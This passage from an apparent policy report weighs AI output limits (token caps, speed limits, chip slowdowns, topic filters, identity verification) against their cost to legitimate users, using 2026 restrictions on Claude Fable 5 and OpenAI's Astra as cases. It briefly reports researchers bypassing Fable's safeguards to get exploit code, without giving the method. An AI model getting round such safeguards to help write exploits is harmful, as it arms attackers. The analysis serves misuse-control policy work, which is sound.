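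Ma and colleagues leave it to others to work out how to detect when a chip should be slowed, but suggest that either a detector on the chip or a cryptographically signed order from a trusted authority could trigger the slowdown. A commercial chip often serves many customers at once (the simulations assumed that output was generated for 128 requests at a time), so slowing one suspect would slow everyone sharing the chip unless the company first moved the suspect to another one.

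In principle, chip-level controls could limit an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware, which account-based caps cannot do. But chip owners would have to accept that someone else could slow their chips down, and chips already in use would still run such models at full speed.

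## What output limits cost legitimate users

Most output limits also restrict legitimate users. Slowing a suspect's chip, for example, slows everyone else whose requests run on it. A token cap mainly hurts people who give agents long technical jobs, while a cap on reply length or speed makes almost any conversation worse. Security workers probably lose the most because they need the same skills as attackers. Limits aimed at particular topics or users spare most people, but security workers are the people they are most likely to restrict by mistake.

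### Which work a token cap interrupts

When AISI raised agents' budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens, their scores on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard mathematical and academic questions, budgets of up to 5 million tokens raised scores by about 22%. Going back to the small budgets would lower the software score by about a fifth (1 − 1/1.25 = 20%) and the academic score by slightly less (18%). On medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so a cap at that level would not lower scores.

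Output limits mostly affect legitimate users who have long tasks. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking puzzles, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Very roughly, an agent needs thousands of tokens for what a person does in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A cap of one million tokens would hardly affect someone who wants an email rewritten or a symptom explained, but it would stop an agent partway through an afternoon's programming.

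Longer tasks used more tokens in both software and hacking, so a token cap blocks long tasks whether or not they are harmful. A cap low enough to stop The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, would probably also stop many 20-hour programming jobs.

Users who can wait lose less under a limit on output speed than under a limit on total output. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two programs that run models as agents, Codex and Terminus-2, on a set of computer tasks with time limits. With OpenAI's models, Codex scored much higher at the standard limits, but most of the gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower, not because it was less capable. A rate limit would presumably have a similar effect. Patient users, including patient attackers, would still get their results, but later, while users with deadlines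 would not get them in time.

Some security work needs little computation. Kassianik and colleagues had agents answer 31 questions about break-ins at a fictional company by searching its computer logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls in total, compared with 4,450 for DeepSeek at the lower limit. The questions are old and public, and models could answer some of them without the logs, so the scores are probably too high. Still, a moderate cap seems unlikely to hinder someone investigating a past break-in. People looking for undiscovered flaws, however, do much the same work as attackers and need a similar budget.

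### What people lose when replies are short or slow

People who talked to the slowed-down persuader enjoyed the conversation less and felt they had learned less. Visitors to the French comparison site compar:IA also seem to prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often, or nearly 10 points for each doubling. Longer answers may also be better in other ways, so this association doesn't show what effect a cap would have.

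A limit on facts would also weaken persuasion that most people would welcome. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and other work in which it talked people into them. If a steady supply of facts changes minds in both cases, a cap that makes a propagandist's chatbot 30% less persuasive might do the same to one that corrects false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed if its claims are accurate and people can absorb them, but they warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most. A mild limit might therefore help some readers, but nobody has shown how mild it would need to be.

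How much a delay burdens users depends heavily on its length. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 240 people used GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. They used it in much the same way whether they waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an answer to begin, and they rated the 2-second answers as less useful than the 9-second ones. Many thought the delay meant the AI was thinking, although the long waits frustrated some of them.

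People have less patience with a virtual agent. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made the agents seem less competent and less engaging, and made people less willing to talk to them again. The longest delay was 6.5 seconds, but 33 of the 54 participants disliked the agent with that delay.

On compar:IA, waits of up to about 40 seconds made almost no difference to whether visitors asked a second question. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share who asked one was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth. Only about 23% of all visitors asked a second question, so that drop means roughly one in six fewer visitors asking one. The 92-second delay in the persuasion experiment is close to the waits in those slowest conversations, and may be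 worse for users because compar:IA's visitors could watch the answer appear while they waited.

Chen and colleagues also studied 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use, where the typical reply took 6 seconds. The average chance that a user sent another message was 39%, and it was 2.2 percentage points lower after the slowest tenth of replies than after the fastest tenth. A shorter conversation isn't always worse, because people also stop when they have what they came for.

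A strict speed limit would cause much longer waits than any of these. At 40 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes seven and a half minutes. That might be tolerable in a conversation about an election, but it would be unreasonable for a recipe, which is a good reason to limit only the conversations that pose a risk.

### Defenders and attackers need the same tools

In June 2026, a restriction meant for some of a model's users ended up applying to all of them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it gave only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. An output limit meant for one group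 would have the same problem as this ban if the developer couldn't tell who belonged to the group.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

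Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest, but many security specialists agreed with the company. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, the signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". They also pointed out that Chinese models could do what Fable had done, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

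These objections conflict, because defenders lost little if freely available models are just as good, and the government had more reason to worry if they are much worse. The best answer is probably that the bypass exposed only common skills, while the order also withdrew Mythos 5, which had much rarer skills, from partners using it for defence.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Mozilla used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox. Earlier work with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find 22 security-sensitive bugs in another version. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in model, but the gap suggests that defenders sent back to a weaker model could miss many vulnerabilities. Stokel-Walker adds that sudden restrictions could push companies, especially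 those outside the United States, towards Chinese models or workarounds that are harder to monitor.

Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, suspected that the government had wanted to block everyone, including ordinary users, from the start and had used export controls because they were the legal tool available. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

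Less than three months later, OpenAI restricted its own model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but reserve advanced security work for a small group of testers, then expand access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing weaknesses.

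OpenAI warned other users that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks with no obvious connection to security. People who run long technical tasks may therefore be among those most affected by monitoring, and they would also lose the most from a token cap.

### Limits by topic, by user or after a warning

A developer can restrict requests about dangerous subjects and leave other requests alone. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a request to Fable looks like offensive hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. The checks also cover files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Fable 5 refused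 every hacking puzzle but only 5 of 93 attempts at the log investigation, so its safeguards distinguish attack from at least one kind of defence.

These filters can improve quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after a September release. By then, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

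Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly restricted Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after a backlash. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false alarms, but that hiding the limit had been "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden speed limit would be even harder to detect, because users would probably blame the slowness on a busy server.

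Limits can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for fewer restrictions on its Opus models. This helps an established security company more than a student or volunteer who has trouble proving what they do. Some attackers will also get through identity checks.

Tightening limits only after a warning sign affects the fewest people. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra refuses a wider range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. But attackers face no extra limits until something looks suspicious, and careful ones may never be flagged.

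### A thousand ordinary users for each attacker

Suppose a service has 100,000 ordinary users and 100 attackers. A cap on everyone slows 1,000 ordinary users for each attacker. If a targeted rule slows a share *f* of the ordinary users and a share *d* of the attackers, the ratio becomes

1,000 × *f* / *d*.

The rates below are invented to show how much the choice of rule can matter. The topic filter catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary users, or 5,000 people. Of those, 4,000 work in security, and 90% of those 4,000 can prove it if asked. Verification also lets through 10% of attackers. Across the whole service, 40% of ordinary users choose to verify.

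| Who is slowed | Ordinary users slowed | Attackers slowed | Ordinary users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone who hasn't been verified | 60,000 | 90 | 667 |
| Anyone the topic filter flags | 5,000 | 90 | 56 |
| Anyone the filter flags, except verified security workers | 1,400 | 81 | 17 |
| Anyone who sets off a warning sign | 500 | 60 | 8 |

Even with the topic filter, fewer than 2% of the people it slows are attackers, which works out to 56 legitimate users for every attacker. When attackers are this rare, the best way to improve that ratio is to flag fewer legitimate users. Cutting false alarms by 85%, as Anthropic did with its biology fallbacks, would lower it to about 8, while catching every attacker would lower it only to 50.

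The option with the lowest ratio isn't necessarily the best, because the attackers it misses also do damage. Suppose being slowed costs each ordinary user $5. Moving from the warning sign to the topic filter slows 30 more attackers and costs users another $22,500, or $750 per extra attacker. Slowing everyone catches the last ten attackers but costs users another $475,000, or $47,500 per attacker. This last step would be worthwhile only if slowing one of those attackers prevented at least $47,500 of harm, which is plausible for an attack on a hospital but not for most spam.

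Being slowed probably costs each security worker far more than $5. If it costs each of them $200, the topic filter's mistakes cost $805,000 in total. Exempting those who can verify their work reduces this to $85,000 but lets nine more attackers through. The exemption saves $720,000, so it is worth having unless each of those nine would do more than $80,000 of additional damage.

Misjudging a user also does less harm when the developer slows the service instead of refusing it. A developer could limit a suspicious account to one million tokens a day while somebody reviews it. If the review takes a day, an innocent user can still finish short jobs, while an attacker who needs 30 million tokens gets about 3% of them.
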